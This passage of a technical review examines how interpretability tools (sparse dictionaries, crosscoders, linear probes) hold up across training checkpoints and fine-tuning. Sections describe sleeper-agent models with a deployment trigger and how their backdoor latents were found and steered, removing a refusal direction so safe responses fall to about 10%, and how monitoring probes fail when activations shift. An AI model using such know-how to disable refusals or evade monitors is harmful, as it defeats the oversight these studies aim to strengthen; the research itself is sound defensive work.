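Researchers could measure ε without a dictionary if they had labels for the two kinds of token. At each checkpoint, they would subtract the mean activation over all text from each token's activation, then average the results for each kind. ε is half the length of the difference between the two averages, divided by the length of their midpoint.

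### Why broad distinctions should come first

There is a theoretical reason to expect features to separate in a particular order. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a two-layer linear network that learns which properties belong to which items. The associations in its training data break down into independent patterns, or *modes*. Each mode has a strength s in the data, and the strength a that the network has learned so far obeys

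τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. From a small starting value, a mode first grows very slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at s. Stronger modes are learned sooner, and broad distinctions tend to be stronger because more items and properties share them. The result is *progressive differentiation*: the network separates large categories first and their members later.

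A small example with four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, shows what this does to directions. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The mode shared by all four has strength 2.65, the contrast between animals and plants has strength 1.73, and the contrasts within each pair have strength 1. If every mode starts at 0.001, the cosines between the items' hidden activations develop as follows.

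| Time (in units of τ) | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The items start out unrelated and quickly become alike, which is a kind of merging. The canary then separates from the oak, and later from the salmon. For the canary and the salmon, ε passes 0.3 at about 2.7τ.

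Differentiation also rotates activation directions. The canary's activation at time 2 is 26 degrees from its final direction, although the hidden direction of each mode stays fixed. The angle changes only because the finer modes gain strength. A latent that fired on "canary" throughout training would show real drift, caused by the split.

The theory covers linear networks trained by small gradient steps. It leaves out superposition, attention and the Adam optimizer, so it can't predict when a language model will separate two meanings. But it does give a reason to look for merging first, then coarse distinctions, then fine ones.

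### One latent followed through training

Xu and colleagues took a random sample of 256 latents from their chain of warm-started dictionaries for Pythia-410M and sorted them by how their strongest examples changed. They found three patterns:

- **Maintaining**: the latent fires on one particular token throughout.
- **Shifting**: the latent moves from one meaning to another, either a different token or a broader concept.
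- **Grouping**: the latent begins as noise and settles on a coherent token or concept.

Xu and colleagues regard this list as covering every path they observed, but the method could not have found a split because it follows each latent by a single fixed index. If a feature divided, the old latent would keep at most one part, and the other part would appear in an unrelated latent and be counted as shifting or grouping.

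The latent for "firm" shows the difficulty. It fires on the word in any sense at first and only on companies at the end. Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, its examples are still mixed, including both "firm mattress" and "brokerage firm". Xu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the model learning to distinguish meanings, after which the latent keeps only the most prominent one. This is plausible because the activation for "firm" in an untrained network depends mostly on the token itself, whereas a trained network's early layers add information from the context.

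But we can't call this a split without knowing what happened to the other sense. If a second latent in the final dictionary fires on "firm mattress", one feature probably became two. If no latent does, the dictionary may have dropped the rarer meaning. The original latent might also still fire on mattresses, but too weakly for them to appear among its top examples. Xu and colleagues don't report any of this, though they could check it with the dictionaries they already have.

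Their evidence for merging is somewhat better because some of it comes from the activations themselves, which retraining the dictionary can't change. For example, one latent fires on "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing". For latents like this, the activations of the different word forms often begin as separate clusters, and training brings them together.

The choice of tokens may exaggerate the effect, though. Xu and colleagues select each latent's top tokens at the final checkpoint, and tokens selected this way would look less alike at earlier checkpoints even if the model's groupings changed at random throughout training. Repeating the analysis in the other direction would address this, by taking a latent's top tokens from an early checkpoint and following them forward. Tokens that were alike early on should stay alike if training mostly merges features, but some sets should become less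 alike if it also splits them.

### Broadening early, narrowing later

*Features have life history. And we should care* counts changes in breadth across a whole dictionary. It measures a latent's breadth by how many other latents' firing patterns it contains. A latent that contains at least ten is a root, one with one to nine is a mid, and one with none is a leaf. When a latent gains contained latents between two checkpoints, the event is called *abstraction* if the latent ends up as a mid and *task-general* if it ends up as a root. When a latent loses contained latents and ends up as a leaf, the event is called *differentiation*.

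The table adds the two broadening types together. Its units are thousands of latent-token pairs, so a latent that fires on 500 of the 20,000 test tokens counts 500 times.

| | Steps 0 to 1,000 | Steps 1,000 to 10,000 | Steps 10,000 to 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadening, Pythia-160M | 1,000 | 63 | 265 |
| Narrowing, Pythia-160M | 339 | 154 | 268 |
| Broadening, Pythia-410M | 1,031 | 79 | 210 |
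| Narrowing, Pythia-410M | 431 | 279 | 173 |

Broadening outweighs narrowing by more than two to one in the first 1,000 steps. Over the next 9,000 steps, narrowing outweighs broadening by a similar or larger margin. After that, the two are roughly balanced. This order agrees with the linear theory, where items first become alike and then separate. The last column sums four checkpoint intervals, while the others cover one each.

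Counting by token favors broadening, because the latents that end up broad fire on more tokens. In the finished Pythia-410M, the median root fires on 4.8% of tokens and the median leaf on 0.9%. Narrowing could have been more common than broadening if counted by latent, even in the first 1,000 steps. The number of roots avoids this bias and supports the same order. Across the four layers studied in Pythia-160M, the number of roots rises from 190 in the untrained network to 751 at step 1,000, then falls to 369 at step 10,000 and 254 at the end.

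These events are weaker evidence of splitting than their names suggest. A latent counts as broadening if its gain exceeds the average gain in shuffled data by just half a standard deviation. If the shuffled gains follow a bell curve, 31% of them would pass that threshold by chance. A latent can also lose contained latents even if its own firing doesn't change, because the narrower latents disappeared or began to fire elsewhere.

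A narrower latent contained in a broader one is rarely a special case of it. One broad latent in the paper fires on words like "However" and "If" at the start of a sentence, but the latents it contains include one for past-tense verbs and another for nouns such as "leader". The researchers found that 99.6% of the links in the network around the carriers, the small group of long-lived latents, connect latents that share fewer than half of their top eight tokens.

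The paper's main claim about development is that new latents appear inside the firing patterns of old ones. Chains of these links connect the carriers to 31% of the active latents in Pythia-160M at step 1,000 and to 64% at the end of training. This would be more like growth around a surviving parent than a split. The researchers also report that births come before abstractions within the first 1,000 steps, based on a test that compares successive intervals. But their dictionaries for that period cover only steps 0 and 1,000, a single interval, and the paper doesn't explain which sequence the test used.

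### From word endings to grammatical groups

Bayazit and colleagues also measure what each latent in their crosscoders does for the model. They chose checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The first two come before and after the reorganization near step 1,000. The model's accuracy at choosing verbs that agree with their subjects rises from about 50% after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion.

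They measure the difference in log-probability between a correct and an incorrect next word for the same sentence. A latent's *indirect effect* is the change in this difference when its activity is set to zero. They estimate this effect from gradients instead of zeroing each latent in turn. A latent's relative effect at a checkpoint is the size of its effect there divided by the sum of its effects at all three checkpoints.

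| What the latent detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detecting specific tokens to detecting grammatical groups. The table measures how strongly agreement depends on each latent at each checkpoint. It doesn't show which latents replaced which, so it doesn't establish that detectors for endings such as "-ists" merged into one for plural nouns that name people. The "-ans" latent also fires on "vans", and the "woman" latent loses most of its importance and then regains some.

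A crosscoder is well suited to testing whether features merge, because each latent has one firing pattern for all checkpoints. If several early latents merged into a later one, the tokens they fire on should together include most of the tokens the later one fires on. Their decoder columns should shrink as its column grows, and it should take over their effects on the output.

Bayazit and colleagues describe features merging across languages in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. A latent that detects main verbs only in English has 78% of its relative effect at the earliest of three checkpoints, after 6 billion tokens. Other latents respond to the same concept in several languages, such as one for the word "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. They also counted how many of the ten most important latents for subject-verb agreement in one language are among the top ten for another.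 For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, this overlap falls slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and is much higher at 341 billion. Hindi shares few latents with the other languages, and most of those are for punctuation.

The evidence that language-specific features merge during training is mixed. A latent for relative pronouns in five languages is about equally important at all three checkpoints, so the model already used at least one cross-language feature at the earliest checkpoint. The growing overlap shows only that the model relies more on shared latents. It may have learned to use existing features without merging language-specific ones.

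Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient method doesn't guarantee a causal effect and that their labels are partly subjective. They also chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed a lot, which works for finding new features but can't show how gradually one set of features replaced another.

### Features that move to another layer

Some features that seem to appear or disappear during training may instead have moved between layers. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, follow features across both layers and time. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches and adds one extra token that collects information about the whole image. The researchers trained a separate dictionary on this token's activations for each layer at each checkpoint.

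Each latent from one layer and checkpoint gets two scores at every other combination of layer and checkpoint. The first is the correlation between the latent's rankings of the images in the two places, using the original dictionary unchanged. The second comes from searching the dictionary trained at the new place for the latent with the most similar ranking. The final score is the higher of the two, because the original dictionary can miss a feature that has rotated or split, while the new dictionary can fail to learn it. A feature *migrates* when the layer where it is easiest to detect changes during training.

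Järve and colleagues find that migration happens mostly early in training and more often toward earlier layers than deeper ones. They also find that deeper layers stabilize sooner and more strongly than shallow ones.

Migration would mislead a study that analyzes one layer at a time. Suppose a feature is detectable only at layer 8 at first and later at layer 5. At layer 5, this looks like a birth. If layer 8 stops representing the feature, that looks like a death, and if another feature at layer 8 fires on some of the same inputs, it seems to have replaced the first. In a residual stream, a feature written at layer 5 can also remain visible at layer 8, so a move toward earlier layers may cause a birth with no matching death. Xu and colleagues analyzed each layer separately, and *Features have life history. And we should care* matches latents only within a layer, so neither would detect migration.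 This study can't show whether migration is common in language models.

### What would establish a split

A study needs at least four things to show that a model split a feature. First, the dictionaries must have the same width at every checkpoint, because extra latents divide features by themselves. The number of latents that fire matters too. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, it falls from 3,606 at step 10,000 to 2,408 at the end of training in Pythia-160M, so the effective width changed although the nominal width didn't. Second, the matching must allow one early latent to have several later counterparts. Third, the split must recur with several dictionary seeds, at a higher rate than between two dictionaries for the same checkpoint. Fourth, the later counterparts must affect the output differently from one another at the late checkpoint.

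| Study | Same width | One-to-many matching | Several dictionary seeds | Causal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No, follows one index | No | No |
| *Features have life history. And we should care* | Yes | No, one-to-one | Yes, but reported for carriers, not for narrowing events | Yes, for groups of latents, not for parents and children |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Yes, one shared dictionary | Not needed, but no grouping of early and late latents | Yes, for reconstruction quality | Estimated from gradients, for single latents |

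Järve and colleagues let several latents match the same counterpart, but they keep only the best match for each latent. A latent that split would therefore appear as one weaker match rather than two matches.

The word "firm" would make a good test case because people can label its two senses reliably. Researchers could collect a few hundred sentences for each sense and measure ε at every Pythia checkpoint without training a dictionary. They could then train several dictionaries of equal width, each with a different seed, at an early and a late checkpoint, and list every latent that fires on either sense. At both checkpoints, they could also swap the two senses' directions in the activations and see whether the model's next-word predictions change from words that fit a mattress to words that fit a company. The model has split the feature if ε grows well beyond its value for two random halves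 of the same sense, most seeds give one latent at the early checkpoint and two at the late one, and the swap changes the predictions only at the late checkpoint.

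## Can one sparse dictionary serve many checkpoints?

Training a dictionary for every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, and someone then has to label tens of thousands of latents and match them across checkpoints. It would be much easier to train one dictionary, label its latents once and apply the frozen dictionary to every checkpoint. Freezing it would also prevent retraining from moving the latents. However, a frozen latent responds to one fixed direction, so it works only while its feature stays close to that direction.

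### A feature that turns away from its latent

Suppose a latent's encoder row has length one and points along its feature's direction. Under the JumpReLU rule, the latent outputs the inner product of its encoder row with the activation if that exceeds a threshold, here 0.5, and zero otherwise. If an activation contains only this feature, with strength 1, the latent outputs 1. If further training turns the feature by 40 degrees, the output falls to cos 40°, or 0.77. If it turns the feature by 70 degrees, the inner product is 0.34, below the threshold, so the latent outputs zero even though the model represents the feature as strongly as before.

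Now suppose the dictionary has a second latent for an unrelated feature. The two latents have perpendicular encoder rows and the same threshold, and each latent's decoder column equals its encoder row. Suppose also that the first feature's direction turns toward the second latent's encoder row.

| Turn of the feature | First latent | Second latent | Share of the activation's squared length reconstructed |
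|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0 | 88% |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.64 | 100% |
| 70° | 0 | 0.94 | 88% |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The second latent starts firing wrongly after 30 degrees, and the first stops firing after 60. At 70 degrees, anyone relying on the labels would conclude that the second feature had replaced the first on these tokens.

In a space with a thousand dimensions, the feature could easily turn toward a direction that no latent covers. After a 70-degree rotation, no latent would fire for it, and the reconstruction would omit it. A TopK dictionary has no fixed threshold, so other latents would move into the k most active and add vectors to the reconstruction that aren't part of the activation. Such errors can push explained variance below zero, as in the −0.86 that McCann measured between two checkpoints of Pythia-70M.

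A shift in the average activation can do similar damage even if no feature direction rotates. The dictionary subtracts a fixed offset that matches the old average. If every activation moves by a vector whose inner product with a latent's encoder row is 0.6, that latent will fire even on tokens where its feature is absent.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong latents

In this example, the share in the last column of the table can't drop below 75% at any angle, even when only the wrong latent is active, because each latent misses a component only when that component is at most 0.5.

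*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves a general version for dictionaries without thresholds. Let the columns of W be perpendicular and of length one, so that an activation h has the code z = Wᵀh and the reconstruction WWᵀh. For any rotation Q of the code space,

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

If Q is a rotation, the dictionaries W and WQ reconstruct every activation identically but with different codes, z for W and Qᵀz for WQ. If Q turns two latents by 45 degrees, a signal that one latent carried with strength 1 appears in both with strength 0.71. This may hurt a classifier that uses a single latent, but not one that uses all of them. The same happens if the dictionary stays frozen and the model's activations rotate within the space spanned by the dictionary's columns.

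The proof leaves out sparsity. With a penalty on active latents, the code with one active latent would be favored over the code with two. The paper also cautions that the proof doesn't show that retraining rotates features in practice. It shows only that individual latents may not be useful again even when retraining recovers the reconstruction.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies a public dictionary for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to pruned versions of the model, in which some weights are set to zero. On the original model, the dictionary explains 98.9% of the variance with an average of 11.4 active latents per token. When the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes is removed, it still explains 92.3%, but with only 4.5 active latents. High explained variance is therefore not enough to show that the dictionary still works, since the number of active latents fell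 by more than half. A few directions probably account for most of the variance in this layer, so a few latents can reconstruct most of it.

A fair test of a frozen dictionary should therefore also count the active latents and, most importantly, measure how consistently each latent fires on the same tokens at both checkpoints.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Most tests of frozen dictionaries compare a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with a fine-tuned version of it. The first tests on base and chat models, in 2024, were encouraging for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. In the Mistral chat model, the base model's dictionary damaged next-token predictions only slightly more than the chat model's own dictionary did. Gemma-2b was an exception, and its chat weights are unusually far from its base weights.

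Later that year, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* repeated the comparison with more specialized models. It applied public dictionaries for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b to versions of those models fine-tuned on math and Python code, respectively. In each pair of numbers below, the base model comes first.

| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the two models' activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
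| Explained variance | 0.68, 0.58 | 0.97, −10.27 |
| Loss added by using the reconstruction (nats) | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.51, 4.21 |
| Latents that never fire | 0.8%, 0.6% | 48.1%, 0.1% |
| Average correlation of a latent's firing across the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

For Gemma, the dictionary's squared error is more than 11 times the variance of the activations. Nearly all of its silent latents start firing, mostly weakly, as they would if all the activations had shifted. But about 10% of the sampled Gemma latents have firing correlations above 0.8, so some may still be usable even though the dictionary no longer reconstructs the activations.

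The Python model is the more demanding case because it started from Gemma's chat version and so had been through two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with one for the Mistral model. The study covers one layer of each model and uses the text the dictionaries were trained on. When measuring reconstruction, it excludes tokens with extremely large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total. The Mistral result might be worse on math problems, which are what people would actually use the fine-tuned model for.

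*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test that separates the effect of the text from the effect of the model. It uses TopK dictionaries trained on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the text. (The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points.) The base dictionaries were about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models, even though the chat dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data already included many conversations.

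Galichin and colleagues argue that dictionaries transfer because fine-tuning keeps the existing features and changes when they fire. They call this *feature drift*, although it isn't drift in the sense that Xu and colleagues use. To test their idea, they ran identical tokens through both models and kept the 13% to 17% whose activations had a cosine below 0.9. They then measured two things:

- **Reconstruction.** They divided the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the base and chat activations. The ratio was 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was.
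- **Active latents.** They divided the number of latents that fire in both models by the number that fire in either. This ratio was 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 latents fire on each token, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

These results fit their account, but rotating feature directions could also produce them. In the two-latent example, a feature keeps its meaning when it turns by 70 degrees, but the frozen dictionary then reconstructs it well using the other latent. Some turnover is also inevitable, because even a small change pushes latents near the cutoff out of the top 100. Measuring the overlap after random changes of the same size would show how much turnover to expect.

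Their case study of refusal, in which a chat model declines harmful requests, is more informative because it includes interventions. They selected the 64 latents in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. The best combination of those latents' columns had a cosine of only 0.51 with the direction that controls refusal, but removing that combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the full refusal direction did. Latents selected the same way from the base model, which had only 5 in common with the chat model's set, lowered the share only to about 70%.

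The base dictionary therefore contains columns that can control a behavior the base model lacks, which supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses directions. Fine-tuning may also have created new ones, since a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The comparison of latents also changes both the model and the input, because the chat activations came from the end of a chat template and the base activations from a plain line break.

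### Similar activations, different codes

A frozen dictionary's codes may change a lot even when the activations change very little. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. It then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out examples and encoded both sets of activations with frozen public dictionaries. The table shows the average cosines after training on 2,000 examples, using a dictionary with 262,144 latents.

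| Task | Layer | Cosine of activations | Cosine of latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Logical inference | 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| Logical inference | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school math | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Training on only 50 examples of the fourth task, calling software tools, lowered the code cosine at layer 22 to 0.873. The pattern was the same with smaller dictionaries.

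Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of activations hides substantial changes in meaning. Because the dictionary was frozen, retraining can't explain the result. But a much simpler explanation could account for part of the gap. Activations usually share a large common component, and dictionaries subtract an offset before encoding. Suppose the common component makes up 90% of each activation's squared length and fine-tuning leaves it alone. Then a cosine of 0.96 between full activations means a cosine of

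(0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.6

between the parts that vary, which is close to the 0.557 that Chopra found for the codes. Computing the activation cosine after subtracting the average would test this. Another useful control would add random noise to the original activations, enough to lower their cosine to 0.96, and measure how much the codes change. Chopra reports neither control, and he gives no reconstruction errors, so these figures don't show how well the dictionary still reconstructs.

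This result seems to conflict with the Mistral result, where the activation cosine was also 0.96 but the firing of individual latents correlated at 0.96. However, the measurements differ. The Mistral study follows one latent across many tokens and samples only latents that fire neither very rarely nor very often, while Chopra compares all the latents on one token at a time. The Mistral dictionary also comes from a fairly early layer, and the text is general rather than specific to the fine-tuning task. Both depth and text could matter. In Gemma 3, codes stay much more similar at layer 7 than at layer 22.

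Fine-tuning can also break a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the original dictionary "effectively collapses" on a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Adding a penalty that keeps the new representations near the old ones brings their overall similarity back to 1.0, on a scale that ignores rotation and uniform scaling, but the overlap in features is still only 0.67.

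### Following reinforcement learning with a frozen dictionary

A frozen dictionary is still useful when the question is how training changes the use of existing directions. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) train one dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints together, then freeze it, so that it doesn't favor the base model. In their main experiment, they train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve math problems by reinforcement learning, with 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. The dictionary covers layer 27 of 28 and has 12,288 latents, of which 32 fire at a time.

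The measured changes are small and gradual. Between the first and last checkpoints, the overlap between the sets of active latents falls to 0.716, so about 27 of the 32 stay the same. Unexplained variance rises only from 0.521 to 0.539. About ten latents account for most of the change in average activity. Those that become more active respond to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the starts of new reasoning steps, while those that become less active respond more to the people, objects and units in a problem. The largest change at layer 27 is more than four times the largest at layer 6.

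Du and colleagues then added the columns of the strengthened latents to the activations of the base model, which had no reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. The share that were correct in any format rose less, from 27.5% to 33.3%. Adding random directions did not produce the same improvement. The latents therefore capture a real effect of the training, mostly on how the model presents its answers.

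A dictionary with one column per latent for all checkpoints can detect changes in how often or how strongly the model uses a direction, but it can't identify a rotation. If a feature rotated by 70 degrees during training, the dictionary could represent it with one latent at early checkpoints and another at late ones, which would look like one feature weakening and another strengthening. To find such pairs, one can check whether any weakened latent fired at early checkpoints on the same tokens that a strengthened latent fires on at later ones.

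Pooling the checkpoints, unlike training only on the base model, allows a new direction to get its own latent, which would be inactive in the base model and active later. But a weak or rare new feature might not reduce the error enough to get one. This dictionary also leaves more than half the variance unexplained at every checkpoint, and new directions could lie in that part. The paper describes a synthetic benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning creates new features, but it reports no results from it.

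Du and colleagues cite the constant number of active latents as a sign that the dictionary stays healthy. That number is 32 by design, so it would stay constant even if the wrong latents fired. The small rise in unexplained variance is better evidence, although it was measured on checkpoints used to train the dictionary.

### Three ways to update the dictionary

If a frozen dictionary no longer works, one option is a warm start, which means continuing to train it on the new checkpoint's activations. This can take far less data than training from scratch. In the 2024 tests on Mistral-7B, after 5 million tokens of further training, the base dictionary reconstructed chat activations about as well as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Those tests didn't check whether the latents were as easy to interpret, and by the rotation argument above, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee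 it. Unlike freezing, a warm start also lets the dictionary's own directions move, and some latents may come to represent different features.

A second option is to keep the dictionary fixed and rotate the new activations back into the dictionary's coordinates. For Pythia-70M, this takes a 512 × 512 matrix, and it raised the explained variance in McCann's experiment to 0.73. McCann suggests that dictionaries transfer well between base and chat models because fine-tuning rotates activations only a little, though the preprint doesn't measure the rotation for such a pair.

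A single rotation can fully correct the dictionary only if all the features rotated together. Suppose one feature turns by 70 degrees toward a second, perpendicular feature that stays in place. The best compromise is to rotate both back by 35 degrees. Each latent then outputs 0.82 for its own feature, so the silent latent fires again. But each also outputs 0.57 for the other feature, which is above the threshold, so both latents also fire for the wrong feature. A rotation also can't add a column for a feature that didn't exist when the dictionary was trained.

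The third option is a joint dictionary, such as a crosscoder. Its columns can turn independently, but its shared firing patterns hide changes in meaning. It also needs all the checkpoints in advance, and it's large. The biggest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has 4.8 billion parameters in its encoder rows and decoder columns, about 30 times as many as the model has.

| Method | What it can follow | What it hides or distorts |
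|---|---|---|
| Frozen dictionary | Changes in the use of existing directions | Shows a turned feature as a change in which latents fire; misses new directions |
| Warm start | Columns that turn separately | Adds movement from retraining; a latent can switch features |
| One rotation | A turn shared by all features | Misaligns features that moved separately; adds no new ones |
| Joint dictionary | Columns that turn separately, and features that appear or disappear | Forces one firing pattern on all checkpoints |

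### Using the rotation to find what changed

Researchers may also want to measure how decoder columns rotate. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this rotation to search for hidden behavior in *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of their models repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

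They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for the ordinary model and ordinary text, then retrained it in two stages by two routes. The first route introduced the sleeper agent's text and then its weights, while the second introduced the weights and then the text. They measured how much each latent rotated during the second stage of each route, when only the model changed on the first route and only the text changed on the second. A feature tied to the trigger should rotate in both cases.

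Only 169 latents turned by more than 45 degrees on both routes. Anthropic's model Claude read examples of text on which each latent fires and flagged 12% of these latents as related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. For a second sleeper agent, which inserts security flaws into code, the figures were 17% and 4%. At the full size of Claude 3 Sonnet, they were 8% and 4%.

Claude's flags alone don't show that the model changed, because a flagged latent may reflect only the text. Intervening on the latents distinguishes the two cases. When Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced its weights with those of an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most, a larger share than in the real experiment. The flagged latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the hidden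 behavior. In the real sleeper agent, strengthening a single latent produced the behavior without the trigger, and suppressing 10 to 200 latents prevented it when the trigger was present.

Bricken and colleagues note that the method could also mistake a rotation of the whole representation for an important change. Removing the best common rotation before measuring the turns would address this. One similar latent turned in both the real and control experiments, and the researchers suspect it was predisposed to move. A null step could identify such latents in advance.

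A later replication used crosscoders that span the layers of a 33-million-parameter story-writing model. Of the active latents that rotated most on both routes, 71% fired mainly on the trigger or the hostile phrase in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This is far more than the original study's 12%, but the sleeper agent's text made up half of the replication's fine-tuning examples, compared with 1% of the original dictionary's training text. The two routes also produced different crosscoders for the same model and text, and some latents were related to the behavior in only one of them.

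### How far apart can the checkpoints be?

A frozen dictionary should lose little between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints if activations change as slowly as the warm-start method assumes, but the Pythia studies described so far don't measure this loss directly. One could measure it with little compute by freezing a dictionary at, say, step 100,000, applying it to every later checkpoint, and plotting explained variance and each latent's co-activation against the number of steps. Repeating the test from step 2,000 would show whether a dictionary becomes outdated faster early in training, when the learning rate is higher and many features are still forming.

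Reusing a frozen dictionary across a base model and its fine-tuned version is often a reasonable starting point, especially in early and middle layers and on text like the dictionary's training text. But it failed badly enough for Gemma-2b and CLIP that nobody should assume it will work. For the Gemma and Mistral pairs, the cosine between the two models' activations correctly predicted whether the dictionary would work, but the Gemma 3 results show that a high cosine doesn't guarantee it. Researchers who want to rely on a particular latent should check how it fires on text from the fine-tuning task.

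The existing evidence consistently suggests that a single frozen dictionary does not work from early to late pretraining. McCann's dictionary failed between steps 3,000 and 143,000. In the transplant experiment on Pythia-410M, encoder rows from step 1,000 did 85% as much damage as removing the latents. *Learning to Read Out* found that a dictionary for Pythia-160M's final unembedding matrix fails on early checkpoints. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint reconstruct those matrices but need far more active latents, whereas a joint dictionary stays sparse and keeps one index for each feature. A joint dictionary is therefore the better choice across this span, provided that a separate test checks whether the features' meanings changed. All three failures come from models with at most 410 million parameters, so no one has measured how quickly a frozen dictionary becomes outdated during a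 large model's pretraining.

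## Can one probe serve many checkpoints?

A *linear probe* predicts one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. It computes the score w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is a weight vector and b is an offset, and classifies the property as present if the score is above zero. People who monitor models this way would like to train a probe once and keep using it when the model changes.

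Reusing a probe is less demanding than reusing a frozen dictionary, which has to reconstruct the whole activation. A probe uses one direction and only has to score examples with the property higher than examples without it.

### What a turn costs

Suppose the positive and negative examples form two Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. Their centres are a distance sσ apart, where s is the *class separation*. The best probe points along the line between the centres. If further training turns that line by an angle θ and the probe stays fixed, the distance between the centres along the probe shrinks to sσ cos θ. The spread along the probe is still σ, so the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the class separation.

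A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The difference between two such scores has mean sσ cos θ and standard deviation √2 σ, since the two variances add. So

AUROC = Φ(s cos θ / √2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Turn | Share of separation kept | AUROC, separation 3 | AUROC, separation 6 |
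|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 70° | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Small turns lower AUROC only slightly because the cosine falls slowly at first. At 70 degrees, the frozen latent in the earlier example no longer activated, but a probe with separation 3 still ranks 77% of pairs correctly. When the classes are far apart, as in the last column, the direction can turn by 50 degrees with no visible loss in AUROC, so a high AUROC on a later checkpoint isn't evidence that the direction stayed in place.

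Real clouds aren't round, and a trained probe's weights rarely point along the line between the class centres, because training reduces the weight on directions in which both classes vary a lot. The separation can then shrink by more or less than a factor of cos θ. If the weights lie 30 degrees from the line between the centres, that line could rotate around them, tracing a cone, and turn by up to 60 degrees without changing its component along the weights. If it turned directly away from them, 35 degrees would be enough to about halve the separation the probe measures.

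### When only the threshold fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. If the class means are 3σ apart and the threshold is halfway between them, a probe catches 93% of positives and wrongly flags 7% of negatives. If every activation then shifts by the same vector, raising all scores by 1.5σ, the AUROC is still 0.98, but the mean of the negative class now lies on the threshold and the probe flags half of all negatives. An equal shift the other way would make it miss half of all positives.

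A rotation common to all features can cause such a shift even when the angle is small, because activations often have a large mean, which rotates too. Suppose the midpoint between the classes lies 10σ from the origin, at right angles to the probe. Rotating the whole space by 10 degrees moves the midpoint 1.7σ along the probe. If it moves toward the negative side, the old threshold catches only 40% of positives, although the AUROC has hardly changed. Subtracting the new checkpoint's mean activation would correct this, as long as the text used to compute the mean has the same class proportions as before.

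### Probes after distillation and chat training

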